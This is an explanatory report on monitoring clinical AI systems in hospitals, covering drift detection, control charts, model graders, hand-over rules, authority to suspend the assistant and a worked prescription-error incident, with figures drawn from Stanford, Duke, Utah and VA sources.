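Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, bases its monitoring on a duty to act when an AI system goes wrong. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides this monitoring into three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs and whether changes in other hospital systems have disturbed it. Performance covers whether its output stays accurate, and impact covers whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. For every measure, the monitoring plan specifies a review date, who must respond and what that person does.

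The renewal network could use the same plan but track inputs and staff behaviour separately, because both can change before anyone can measure a fall in accuracy.

| Question | Measures | Data source | Delay | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Failed requests, response times, drafts written without a potassium result | Technical trace | Minutes | On-call engineer |
| Have the inputs changed? | Missing tests, new units or drug codes, languages patients write in | Data feeds, compared with earlier months | Days | Data analyst |
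| Are the outputs right? | Disagreement with a pharmacist who decides independently, serious errors | Random sample of drafts and hand-overs | Weeks | Lead pharmacist |
| How do staff use it? | Rejected drafts, changes to drug or dose, complaints | Audit log, help-desk tickets | A week | Each clinic's clinical lead |
| What happens to patients? | Dangerous potassium levels and emergency visits within 90 days of a renewal | EHR, pharmacy and insurance records | Three months or more | Patient safety officer |

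The data that arrive fastest are also the easiest to collect, so a hospital's dashboard can be detailed but show mainly that its servers are running. Software can run without interruption while it produces bad answers. Yeh and colleagues describe a fault of this kind that Duke's team found in Scout in May 2026. The component that gathers evidence from the chart could occasionally fail partway through, and because of a gap in the timing of the evidence check, Scout could in principle have answered with no evidence. A monitor that counted only completed tasks would have missed this fault. The team moved the check to just before the final answer.

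Averages can also hide slow responses. Scout's median response took about 40 seconds, but one response in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

Staff behaviour is harder to interpret. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), an online guide for academic hospitals, points out that if prescribers reject many drafts, the drafts may be wrong, or correct but badly presented. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests also looking for clusters of rejections, help-desk tickets and changes in how long staff take to deal with an output. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a British platform that tracks how often radiologists agree with their AI as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. However, agreement also rises when the AI improves. The platform has so far run only in simulated clinical environments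 at two National Health Service sites.

The vendor can see some of these measures and the hospital can see others. The EU AI Act requires monitoring after a high-risk system reaches the market, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends that the purchase contract divide the work between vendor and hospital. Without that division, each may assume that the other is counting missed blood tests.

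### Accuracy figures and the Epic sepsis score

Three measures describe different aspects of how well software predicts an event. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match what happens. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 should have the event.

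Vendors often advertise a fourth measure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

A model can have a good AUC and still produce nearly useless alerts. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUC passed the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. Staff who visit ten flagged patients and find that only one or two needed help will soon stop visiting.

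Positive predictive value can also fall even when the software has not changed. Suppose a sepsis alert has 80% sensitivity and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. If 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the alert flags 40 of them and 95 others, so 30% of the alerts are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 have sepsis, the alert flags 16 of them and 98 others, so only 14% are right. The network should therefore record how common the condition is alongside the accuracy of the alerts.

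Epic's sepsis score is the best-known example of a clinical tool falling short of its advertised accuracy. According to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, the vendor reported an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine measured an AUC of 0.63 on their own patients, about the same as that of a much simpler severity score that clinicians already used.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 governance frameworks, 16 of which emphasised maintenance and monitoring. But *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024 only 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after introducing it, and that most of those had no continuous check for drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites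 a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools came with a plan for surveillance after release.

### Changed inputs and worse outputs

Dolin and colleagues argue that a hospital should test separately for changes in the data and for drops in performance, because either can happen without the other.

The data analyst needs to know what each input is for, as well as how much it has changed. Suppose the average age of patients asking for renewals rises from 61 to 62. With 5,000 requests a month, a statistical test would easily show that the change is not due to chance, but the change would probably make no difference to the drafts. A much smaller change could be dangerous if, for example, one laboratory starts reporting kidney results in a different unit. This may affect only 3% of requests, but the assistant could misread the kidney results in all of them.

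In other cases, known as concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. If a new guideline requires kidney tests every six months instead of every twelve, the assistant will keep approving eight-month-old tests, and checks on the data feed will not detect the error. *Evaluation and Monitoring* gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed patients, treatments and record-keeping so much that many models trained on older data became unreliable, though their predictions appeared as confident as before.

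Input checks are still worth having because they can prompt a pharmacist to review the affected drafts the same week, before any harm shows up in outcome data.

### Why patients' outcomes are hard to count

**Some outcomes are reported late or never.** For months, nobody connected the lisinopril patient's emergency visit with her renewal. If she had gone to another network's hospital, her own network might never have known about the visit. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing systems, lists late or unobtainable outcomes as a central obstacle to real-time monitoring. The network can use earlier signs, such as a pharmacist's call about a dose or a cancelled order, but these reveal only errors that somebody noticed.

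**Treatment can prevent the event the AI predicted.** Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would end up in intensive care if nobody acted. Staff treat them early and keep 25 of the 60 out of intensive care. Because the treatment worked, the records show 35 correct alerts instead of 60, and the alert looks less accurate than it was. If the vendor retrains the model on those records, the model may learn to rate patients like those 25 as low risk.

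Having a clinician review whether each alert was justified when it appeared avoids part of the problem. A comparison group whose alerts stay hidden, as in Penda Health's first study, provides clearer evidence. But a hospital can justify hiding alerts only while it is genuinely uncertain whether they help.

**An overall disagreement rate can hide a problem at one clinic.** Suppose a clinic that handles 10% of requests starts sending incomplete medication lists, and pharmacists' disagreement with the assistant there rises from 9% to 25%. The rate across the whole network, also normally 9%, would rise only to 10.6%. A random sample of 200 cases would include about 20 from that clinic, with about five disagreements instead of the usual two. That is too few cases for a usable estimate, so the lead pharmacist would have to draw extra cases from small clinics and from groups such as patients who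 write in Spanish. *Evaluation and Monitoring* adds that American hospitals have a legal duty to identify and reduce discrimination in their use of decision-support tools.

Performance figures can also vary over time. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that had an overall AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during that period.

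**Free text has no single right answer**, and two good summaries of the same chart can have almost no sentences in common. Stanford University (2026) reports that physicians found omissions in 25% of 100 hospital discharge summaries written with AI, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. One summary included a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were to prevent a different problem. One physician thought the summary was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk.

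For prescription renewals, reviewers can check whether the drug, dose and decision are right, whether any statement contradicts the record, and whether the summary omits something that could change the decision. These questions are more specific than whether the summary is good. Two pharmacists should also judge the same 100 cases separately before monitoring starts. If they disagree on six, much of a 9% disagreement rate with the assistant may reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

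### Detecting a rise from 9% to 13%

Suppose a pharmacist independently decides 200 randomly chosen renewals each month and usually disagrees with the assistant on 9%, or 18 cases. This rate will vary by chance from month to month even if nothing changes. A control chart plots the monthly results and marks a line above which chance is an unlikely explanation.

The line is usually set three standard deviations, or three sigma, above the average. For a proportion p in a sample of n cases, one standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.09 × 0.91/200), or about 2.02 percentage points. Adding three standard deviations, or 6.07 points, to the 9% average puts the line at about 15.1%. The chart signals when the pharmacist disagrees with 31 or more of the 200 decisions.

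If the disagreement rate jumps to 20%, the chart will almost certainly signal in the first month. If it rises only to 13%, the expected number of disagreements is 26 a month, and each month has only about a 17% chance of reaching the 31 needed for a signal. The network would wait almost six months on average, with about a 10% chance of going a whole year without a signal. Each month at the higher rate adds about 200 doubtful decisions among the 5,000 requests.

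A cumulative-sum chart finds small, lasting changes sooner because it remembers earlier months. For this sample it could work as follows:

1. Take the month's number of disagreements and subtract 22, the midpoint between the usual 18 and the 26 that the network wants to detect.
2. Add the result to last month's total. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero.
3. Investigate when the total reaches 11.

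If three months have 26, 24 and 28 disagreements, the running totals are 4, 6 and 12. The chart therefore signals in the third month, although no single month reached 31.

| Method | Reviews a month | Signal | Average wait if the rate rises to 13% | False alarms if it stays at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma chart | 200 | 31 disagreements | 5.8 months | About one in 40 years |
| Cumulative-sum chart | 200 | Total of 11 | 3.4 months | About one in 40 years |
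| Three-sigma chart, larger sample | 400 | 54 disagreements | 2.4 months | About one in 40 years |
| Two-sigma chart | 200 | 27 disagreements | 2.2 months | About one in four years |

At five minutes a case, doubling the sample adds about 17 hours of a pharmacist's time each month. Lowering the line to two sigma adds almost no work, and finding the problem more than three months earlier is worth one false alarm every four years. But if the network keeps twenty such charts for different clinics and patient groups, it should expect a false alarm about every two months. Two sigma may suit the main chart, with higher lines for the others.

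None of these charts will reliably detect rare, serious errors. If 0.2% of renewals contain one, the network has ten a month, but a sample of 200 has only a 33% chance of including any (1 − 0.998^200). The patient safety officer has to search for them directly, for example by reviewing every patient whose potassium rises above 6 within 90 days of a renewal. Reports from pharmacists and patients can also reveal errors that the charts miss, and one confirmed serious error deserves an investigation even when the charts look normal.

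### Using a second model as a grader

A language model can grade all 5,000 renewals for much less than a pharmacist would cost. The grader receives the draft, the patient's reply, the chart data and a list of questions, and marks each draft as acceptable or not. Duke's rules for Scout include audits by a model for tasks approved across the whole health system, along with automated fact-checks and tests of consistency between cases.

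Suppose the grader flags 80% of seriously wrong drafts and 5% of good ones. If 1% of 5,000 drafts are seriously wrong, it flags 40 of the 50 bad drafts and about 248 good ones. A pharmacist could read those 288 drafts in 24 hours and find the 40 bad ones, far more than a random sample of the same size would contain.

The same grader is poor at measuring the error rate. The network could correct for the grader's known mistakes by subtracting the 5% false-flag rate from the share of drafts it flags, then dividing by 0.75 (the 80% detection rate minus the 5% false-flag rate). But if the grader starts flagging 6% of good drafts, this calculation gives an error rate of 2.3% when the true rate is still 1%. The network should use the grader to choose cases for pharmacists to review and use the random sample to track the error rate over time. It should also keep the grader's version fixed and regularly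 test it on drafts that pharmacists have already judged.

A grader may give different answers when asked the same question several times, as the San Diego hospital found with its model. More seriously, it may make the same mistake as the model it grades. If both miss "water tablet", the grader will approve the summary that caused the lisinopril patient's injury.

### Five models checking a brain-bleed detector

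In these sources, the best measurements of shared mistakes come from radiology, not from language models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford team's test of a way to monitor commercial software that looks for bleeding in the brain. Hospitals cannot see inside such products, so the team trained its own five models for the same task on a public collection of 18,370 head scans. These models read each new scan alongside the product. The more of them agree with the product, the more confidence the radiologist can have in its answer.

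The team tried this on 2,919 earlier scans from its own institution, of which 1,315 showed bleeding.

| The product's answer | All five models agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 592 scans, and on 138 of those (23%) all five models made the same mistake, so their agreement would have reassured the radiologist about scans that needed another look. Many of these scans showed very faint bleeding, or something that looked like blood, such as calcification. The paper's breakdown matches its totals only if it sorts scans by the product's answer, and on that reading 117 of the 138 shared mistakes were missed bleeds.

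When the product reported no bleed, the team's rule warned the radiologist only if all five models disagreed with it. A looser rule would catch more missed bleeds but would also send radiologists back to many normal scans.

The value of the warnings depended on how common bleeding was. Where 5% of patients had a bleed, checking the doubtful positive results improved accuracy by 38% relative to the product alone, with a false alarm rate of 0.14%. Checking the doubtful negative results in the same setting improved accuracy by 0.41%, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. These gains assume that the radiologist corrects every mistake the system flags, which is optimistic given how often reviewers miss errors.

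Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking agreement over time, though they have not tested this use. All five models agreed with the product on 55% of scans, so a fall to 45% might indicate a new scanner or a change in patients. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by members of the team, recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to monitor their products after release. Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised, and according to the brief most of those in use lack robust monitoring.

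The renewal network could use this idea by giving each request to two other language models and sending disagreements to a pharmacist. Models from different suppliers would be better than three versions of one model, though they may have learned from much of the same text and so miss the same errors.

### Stanford's monitoring of ChatEHR

Stanford has also published results from applying its monitoring framework to ChatEHR, a system it built to let language models work with patients' records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven automations, each performing one fixed task, and a chat window. In the chat window's first three months, 1,075 trained users used it for 23,000 sessions.

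An automation is easier to monitor because its task does not change. For each automation, the team keeps a set of test cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on, and reruns the set whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. The team also periodically repeats the data extraction for some patients and compares the results with the original extraction. A difference may reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff write notes. When clinicians correct an automation's answer during their work, the team adds the correction to the test set.

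Nobody can write test cases for everything users may ask in the chat window. The team sorts the questions by type, collects users' ratings and checks a 10% sample of sessions for unsupported claims in summaries. The method splits each summary into single facts and compares them with the patient's record. A statement with no support in the record is counted as a hallucination, and one that contradicts the record as an inaccuracy. Summaries averaged an estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies.

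Those averages do not show how many errors mattered, because a wrong date for an old operation counts the same as a wrong dose. The method also checks only what the summary contains, so it cannot find omissions, which were the most common fault in the separate review of Stanford's discharge summaries. A renewal network that copied only this check would catch the false statement "no changes by other doctors", because the patient's reply contradicts it, but would miss the problem if the summary did not mention other doctors at all.

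Stanford's measures of impact mostly concern speed and staff time. The Shah Lab reports that one automation cut referral-sorting time by 17.7% and the backlog from five days to two, while another reduced chart review for surgical infections by 40%. The team estimates first-year savings of $6 million across ChatEHR. For the chat window, it multiplies the number of users by minutes saved and hourly pay. It classes saved time as a "soft" saving because staff spend it on other work. The estimate excludes any value from better care, and the people who measured these benefits also built the system.

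Duke's programme requires more evidence as more people use a saved Scout task. Before about five people may share a task, it must succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of at least five patient cases. With exactly five cases, it must succeed in all of them, because four would be only 80%. A task that fails one of these criteria one time in four would still pass on that criterion in all five cases about 24% of the time (0.75^5). Wider use requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and only two of 752 saved tasks had been approved for the whole health system. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated these thresholds.

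**Staff time and cost of monitoring.** Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for hospitals with few resources. IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff and money to monitor AI comprehensively, and that they rely on manual audits because no ready-made software can do all the monitoring. For the renewal network, 200 reviews take 17 hours a month, and reading a grader's 288 flagged drafts would take another 24 hours. Running the grader may be cheap. Scout's average model cost per task fell from $1.12 in early August 2026 to 25 cents in the month to 23 September. At those prices, grading 5,000 renewals would cost between $1,250 and $5,600 a month.

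Preparation for the monthly reviews is easier to overlook than the reviews themselves. In the earlier study of an AI scribe, Shah, Hines and colleagues had 20 clinicians log the hours they spent each week reviewing cases, writing scoring rules and checking scores. The network should keep similar records so that it can budget for preparation as well as the monthly reviews. Otherwise, nobody will be available to update the questions when a guideline changes.

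### Setting thresholds before launch

The 3,000 reviewed cases in stage 3 give the network a baseline before it moves to sampled review. If reviewers disagree with the assistant on 9% of them, the true rate is probably between 8% and 10%. The network should keep comparing new results with that baseline, not just with the previous month's results. Otherwise, disagreement could rise from 9% to 13% over a year, by a third of a percentage point a month, without any monthly change looking alarming.

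The lead pharmacist and the system owner can then agree on two thresholds for each measure. The lower one starts an investigation, and the higher one requires a decision about restricting the assistant.

| Measure | Investigate | Decide on restrictions | Who responds, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts written without a potassium result | 1% in an hour | 5% in an hour | On-call engineer, 30 minutes |
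| Requests with a missing kidney test | Twice the usual weekly share | No results from one laboratory for a day | Data analyst, next working day |
| Disagreement in the monthly sample | Cumulative total of 11 | 31 cases in one month | Lead pharmacist, two working days |
| Serious error in a reviewed draft | | Any case | Lead pharmacist, same day |
| Potassium above 6 within 90 days | Any case | Any case that the assistant's error contributed to | Patient safety officer, next working day |

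These numbers are starting points, and a network that renewed blood thinners would need stricter ones. IHI recommends closer monitoring for any tool that influences the treatment of very ill patients. *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* recommends establishing in advance which people with authority to decide should be told of monitoring results, so that an analyst who sees a dangerous result already knows whom to tell.

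The network can test the thresholds on data from its silent trial. If they would have produced sixty alarms in two months and only three pointed to real problems, staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Forty measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, would produce an average of two false alarms a week even if the assistant worked perfectly. It is better to begin with a dozen measures that someone has time to investigate and to show the rest in a monthly report.

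For each alarm, the person responsible should record what they found and what they did. If ten alarms in a row lead to no action, the owner should ask whether the threshold is too low or people have stopped checking the alarms. If the threshold is too low, it should be raised and the reason written down. If people have stopped checking, the alarms need more staff time or a different owner.

A missing result should also trigger an alert. If the pharmacist who does the monthly reviews goes on leave and nobody covers for her, the dashboard will show no new disagreements, which can look like good performance.

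## Handing over cases, stopping the system and handling incidents

Monitoring checks for faults across thousands of renewals, but a patient whose lip is swelling needs a clinician immediately, even if the assistant is working perfectly. In case escalation, the AI hands one patient's case to a person. In system escalation, staff report a fault in the AI to someone with authority to restrict or stop it. The network needs both to be available at any hour, often through different people, because the clinician who treats the patient may not know how to switch the assistant off.

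### When the assistant should hand over a case

| Trigger | Example | Who takes the case | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger symptoms | "My lip is swollen" | On-call clinician | 10 minutes, day or night |
| Conflicting sources | The chart lists 20 mg and a specialist's letter 10 mg | The prescriber | Same working day |
| Missing data | The last kidney test is fourteen months old | Clinic nurse, who arranges a test | One working day |
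| Request outside scope | An opioid, or a question about a rash | A clinician in the patient's clinic | One working day |
| The patient's wish | "I'd rather talk to someone" | Clinic staff | One working day |

A swollen lip can be the start of a reaction to lisinopril that closes the airway, so even ten minutes may be too long to wait. The assistant should immediately send a message, approved in advance by clinicians, telling the patient to call emergency services.

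The other limits should be shorter when the patient is running out of tablets. An old kidney test can be handled routinely if the patient has a month's supply, but not if only two tablets are left. Software can estimate the remaining supply from the date and quantity of the last prescription.

Patients shouldn't have to give a reason for asking for a human, because their request is the one handover trigger that still works when the assistant has misunderstood everything else.

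The clinician who takes over needs a short summary that begins with the patient's own words. For the lisinopril patient, it could have been:

- **Patient's words:** "the heart doctor put me on a water tablet"
- **Reason for hand-over:** possible new drug, not on the medication list
- **Latest results:** potassium 4.7 on 11 November
- **Not found:** any letter from the heart specialist
- **Tablets left:** six days
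- **What the patient has heard:** a clinician will reply today

The summary leaves out any recommendation, so as not to sway the clinician.

If nobody accepts an urgent case within ten minutes, the software should call a second clinician. After another ten minutes, it should call the nursing supervisor, who telephones the patient. Routine cases that pass their time limit go to the clinic's lead. A case should stay open until someone records what they did about it, because people can open a message without acting on it. Health systems can lose track of patients' requests on a large scale even without AI. KVIA reports that 13 of 15 Veterans Affairs facilities that inspectors sampled did not track the outcome of nearly a million of 2.1 million call attempts in a year.

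### Staffing 1,400 hand-overs a month

The AI in Utah's pilot handed over 28% of requests. At that rate, the renewal network's clinicians would receive 1,400 cases a month. If each case takes eight minutes, they would need 187 hours. One clinician who did nothing else for eight hours a day, 22 days a month, could finish 1,320, so the backlog would grow by 80 cases every month. On Mondays, if requests arrive evenly, the weekend's cases and that day's would add up to about 140, or nearly 19 hours of work.

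Making the assistant less cautious is a remedy, but it will then miss more cases that need a person. The middle row below applies the Utah physicians' judgements to 5,000 requests, counting a case as missed if neither physician approved the AI's recommendation. The figures in the other two rows are invented to show the trade-off.

| Setting | Handed over | Needed a clinician | Did not | Missed | Clinicians' hours |
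|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 2,000 | 1,030 | 970 | 44 | 267 |
| Utah's rates | 1,400 | 966 | 434 | 108 | 187 |
| Less cautious | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 274 | 133 |

Compared with the middle row, the less cautious setting saves about 53 hours but misses 166 more cases. The more cautious setting finds 64 more cases but takes 80 more hours, or 75 minutes of a clinician's time for each extra case. That time is well used if the patient's potassium is rising dangerously, but excessive if the only question is whether to supply 30 or 90 tablets. The missed cases still reach a prescriber as drafts, but reviewers often fail to notice what is wrong with a draft.

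A network can avoid some of this trade-off by adjusting each trigger separately. If half the unnecessary hand-overs happen because kidney tests are a few days too old, clinicians can reconsider that rule without changing the one about swollen lips.

### How a nurse reports a fault

A nurse who sees a strange draft rarely knows whether the model, a data feed or a colleague caused the problem, and she shouldn't need to find out before reporting it. In the renewal network, every draft has a button for reporting problems. It attaches the request number, and the nurse adds what she saw and whether a patient could be at risk. The screen also shows a telephone number for urgent faults. Whoever investigates should tell her what they found, because people stop reporting if they never hear back.

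IHI's *AI Governance* recommends that hospitals settle who has control, how staff report harm and how escalation works, but it does not set grades or response times. The renewal network could begin with these:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patient has come to serious harm, or could within a day | Wrong doses in signed prescriptions | 15 minutes, at any hour |
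| 2 | Serious harm is possible, but no faulty order has left the network | Drafts omit potassium results | One hour, at any hour |
| 3 | The fault wastes time or confuses people | The assistant asks for tests that patients have already had | Next working day |
| 4 | The fault is a nuisance | It misspells a clinic's name | One month |

Staff should grade a fault by the worst result it could plausibly have, even if a pharmacist caught it this time. Whoever receives the report can raise the grade alone but needs a second person's agreement to lower it.

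### Who may stop the assistant at night

Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) divides that authority into decisions to override the system at once, suspend it across a unit, and bring it back into use.

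In the renewal network, any prescriber can reject a draft. The on-call pharmacist or the nursing supervisor can suspend the assistant everywhere without first reaching the vendor or the system owner. Only the system owner and the lead pharmacist, acting together, can restart it.

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it because an unnecessary stop at night does little harm. About 42 requests arrive between two and eight in the morning, and prescribers would not have signed most of those drafts before breakfast. But if a manager criticises the supervisor for a false alarm, the supervisor will probably wait longer to stop the system next time.

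The sorting of urgent messages must keep running when the rest of the assistant is stopped. Otherwise, a patient with a swollen lip could wait in an unread queue until morning. AAMI (2026), an American association that publishes guidance on medical technology, makes a similar distinction for devices that use cloud computing. A wearable defibrillator can't rely on the cloud to detect a heart attack as it happens, since a lost connection could seriously harm the patient, but it can use the cloud to analyse old heart data. The renewal network could search messages for danger words with simple software on its own servers, which would still work if the assistant or its cloud supplier failed.

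The supervisor also needs choices short of a full shutdown.

| Action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one drug class | Every known error involves that class | The fault may be wider than the first reports suggest |
| Lower the permission level | The assistant collects data correctly but acts on it badly | Staff have to do more of each task |
| Block one site | One clinic's data feed has failed | Other clinics may share the feed |
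| Stop everything except urgent sorting | Nobody knows the cause, the log has failed, or an intruder may control the assistant | Staff renew every prescription by hand |

A hospital that has automated a task can move it back to the draft level. The renewal assistant already only drafts, so it would drop to the support level. In the first hour of a serious incident, staff seldom know how far a fault extends, so they should restrict more than may be necessary and then restore what proves safe. The switches for these restrictions belong in the checking program outside the model, and they have to block drafts already waiting for a signature as well as new ones.

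### Doing the work by hand

At Utah's hand-over rate, the assistant drafts 3,600 renewals a month. Clinicians need 120 hours to review them carefully at two minutes each, but would need 300 hours to write them from scratch at five minutes each. The 180 hours saved equal about one extra clinician every working day.

A network that has cut that position to save money can still stop the system, but patients would start to run out of tablets within days, so managers would find reasons to keep a doubtful system running. The skills needed to work without the assistant can also disappear. A nurse who joined after the launch may never have renewed a prescription without it, and may not know where outside laboratories' results appear in the chart.

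A workable fallback includes a list of open requests that staff can read without the assistant, sorted by how many tablets each patient has left. It also needs a one-page checklist and named people whose managers have agreed to release them from other work. Where state law allows, pharmacists can give a short emergency supply.

The EHR may also be down. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks poor preparation for a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient information second among the hazards of 2026. The network should keep a recent read-only copy of medication lists somewhere that doesn't depend on the EHR.

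Drills show whether any of this works. Twice a year, one clinic could renew prescriptions by hand for a morning, and once a year someone could test the stop procedure at three in the morning. The organisers should record:

- how long it takes to reach a person who can suspend the assistant;
- how long waiting drafts remain available to sign;
- how many renewals each clinician completes in an hour;
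- whether a test message about a swollen lip still reaches someone.

If clinicians finish eight renewals an hour and the plan assumes twelve, the plan needs 50% more staff.

### A dose-unit error, hour by hour

Suppose a developer changes the prompt so that directions for liquid medicines give the dose in millilitres. The assistant changes the unit but keeps the number. One patient takes 10 mg of propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, as 2.5 mL of liquid. Her new draft gives the dose as 10 mL, which contains 40 mg. The checking program misses the error because it compares only the numbers in the old and new doses, and both are 10.

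Only about 1% of requests concern liquids. The limited rollout covered 250 requests, none of which concerned liquids. The chance of that was about 8% (0.99^250). The network then gave the release to every clinic on a Monday, and the fault was discovered on Wednesday of the following week.

| Time | What staff do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 16:40 | A patient's husband calls about the new label. A nurse compares it with the old prescription, reports a grade 1 fault and telephones the on-call pharmacist. | A wrong dose has reached a patient. |
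| 16:55 | The pharmacist stops new drafts and blocks the signing of old ones. She leaves urgent sorting on. | She can't yet tell whether the fault affects tablets too. |
| 17:40 | An engineer uses the log to list nearly 1,200 drafts from the new release. Ordinary software converts the old and new doses to milligrams a day and finds eleven that differ, all liquids. | A search for liquids alone would have missed the same fault in other products. |
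| 18:00 | Staff trace the eleven. Prescribers corrected three, two are unsigned, and six went to pharmacies. The pharmacies cancel two that nobody has collected. | Four patients have bottles with the wrong directions. |
| 18:10 | Clinicians telephone the four, starting with those at greatest risk, and tell each one exactly how much to take. | Stopping propranolol suddenly can be dangerous, so "don't take it" is unsafe advice. |
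| 19:30 | Three patients are well. The fourth fainted on Tuesday and is in another network's hospital. A clinician calls the doctors there. | They need to know about the overdose. |

On Thursday morning the network goes back to the previous release for tablets, while clinicians renew liquids by hand. A clinician speaks again to every patient whose prescription went out with the wrong dose. She explains what happened, including the AI's part in it, and gives each patient a named contact. She does this before the investigation finishes because patients need to know what they took.

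Staff also mark the wrong prescriptions as errors in the chart, without deleting them, and send corrections to the pharmacies and the other hospital. If "10 mL" stayed on the medication list, the assistant would use it as the existing dose at the next renewal, and the checking program would pass it as unchanged.

The new prompt was only part of the cause. The checking program also ignored units, and the test set contained no liquids. Three prescribers had noticed the error, the first on the second day, and fixed it without telling anyone. If the first had reported it then, the incident could have ended a week earlier, before the patient fainted.

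The network restarts the new release only when:

1. the checking program compares the total daily dose and rejects any draft without a unit;
2. the new check blocks all eleven faulty drafts;
3. the release passes a test set that now includes liquids;
4. staff have reached every affected patient and corrected every record;
5. someone who did not build the repair has examined it, and the system owner and lead pharmacist have approved the restart.

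Liquids should stay at the support level for much longer. The assistant would draft about 36 of them a month, so it would take more than eight months to collect the 300 error-free cases needed to show that the error rate is probably below 1%.

### Proving that the AI caused the harm

The other hospital's doctors find that the woman's pulse was 38 when she arrived and recovered as the drug wore off. They find no other explanation. The log shows the wrong draft, and the pharmacy's label shows that the error reached her. This is strong evidence that the assistant's error made her faint.

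The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes treating an AI malfunction as a cause of harm if, without it, the harm would not have happened in that form, or probably would not have. Indirect causes count. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, software misreads a medical image, a physician relies on the result, and the wrong treatment harms the patient. Under this test, a prescriber's signature on the propranolol draft does not by itself rule out the assistant as a cause of harm.

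The same draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users. A vendor could argue that the prescriber made such an error by failing to notice the wrong unit. But experiments have found that reviewers miss many faulty drafts, so that error was to be expected.

The evidence is weaker for the lisinopril patient. Her log proves that the assistant lost a warning about a new drug, but not that this caused her dangerous potassium level. A clinician who saw the warning might have ordered a blood test in time, or might have renewed the lisinopril and trusted the heart specialist to check. It is fair to say that the lost warning probably contributed.

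The records often show only that one event followed another. If 2% of patients go to an emergency department in a given month, about 100 of the 5,000 will do so in the month after a request even if every renewal is correct. Investigators need to compare the actual number of visits with the usual rate, then examine the individual cases.

Published accounts that trace a patient's injury to a mistake by a hospital's AI are hard to find. Errors that people caught in time, such as the misread doses at Duke, are better documented. In a test that involved no patients, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place an electrosurgery electrode over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could cause burns.

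ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first on its 2026 hazard list. It chooses hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests, and ranks them by expert judgement of risk rather than by number of injuries.

### What the Veterans Affairs inspector general found

The lack of documented injuries is less reassuring because health systems have no good way to find them. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Office of Inspector General (OIG), covers two general-purpose chat tools that staff may use with patient information. Inspectors found 135 prompts in an application staff used to share them, of which 79 were clinical. Most of the clinical prompts were for writing notes or summarising care.

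The VA already had safeguards, including testing before release and ongoing monitoring, for an AI scribe that does similar work. It did not apply them to the chat tools, which its leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool produces new text, such as an entry in a patient's record.

They then searched the VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for mentions of AI and found none. But the system had no category for AI, and the VA could not identify records that staff had written with AI. A safety manager might classify a wrong dose as a medication error without knowing that a chatbot had drafted the note. The search therefore provides almost no evidence about how often AI contributed to harm.

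The inspectors had first warned the VA in January 2026. According to MeriTalk's *VHA's AI Use Poses Potential Patient Safety Risk, OIG Says*, they found no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. In their June review, they recommended that the VA define which clinical uses it permits, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and include AI in its safety programmes. The VA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two in full, with a target of April 2027 for all three. It also plans to add an AI category to the reporting system.

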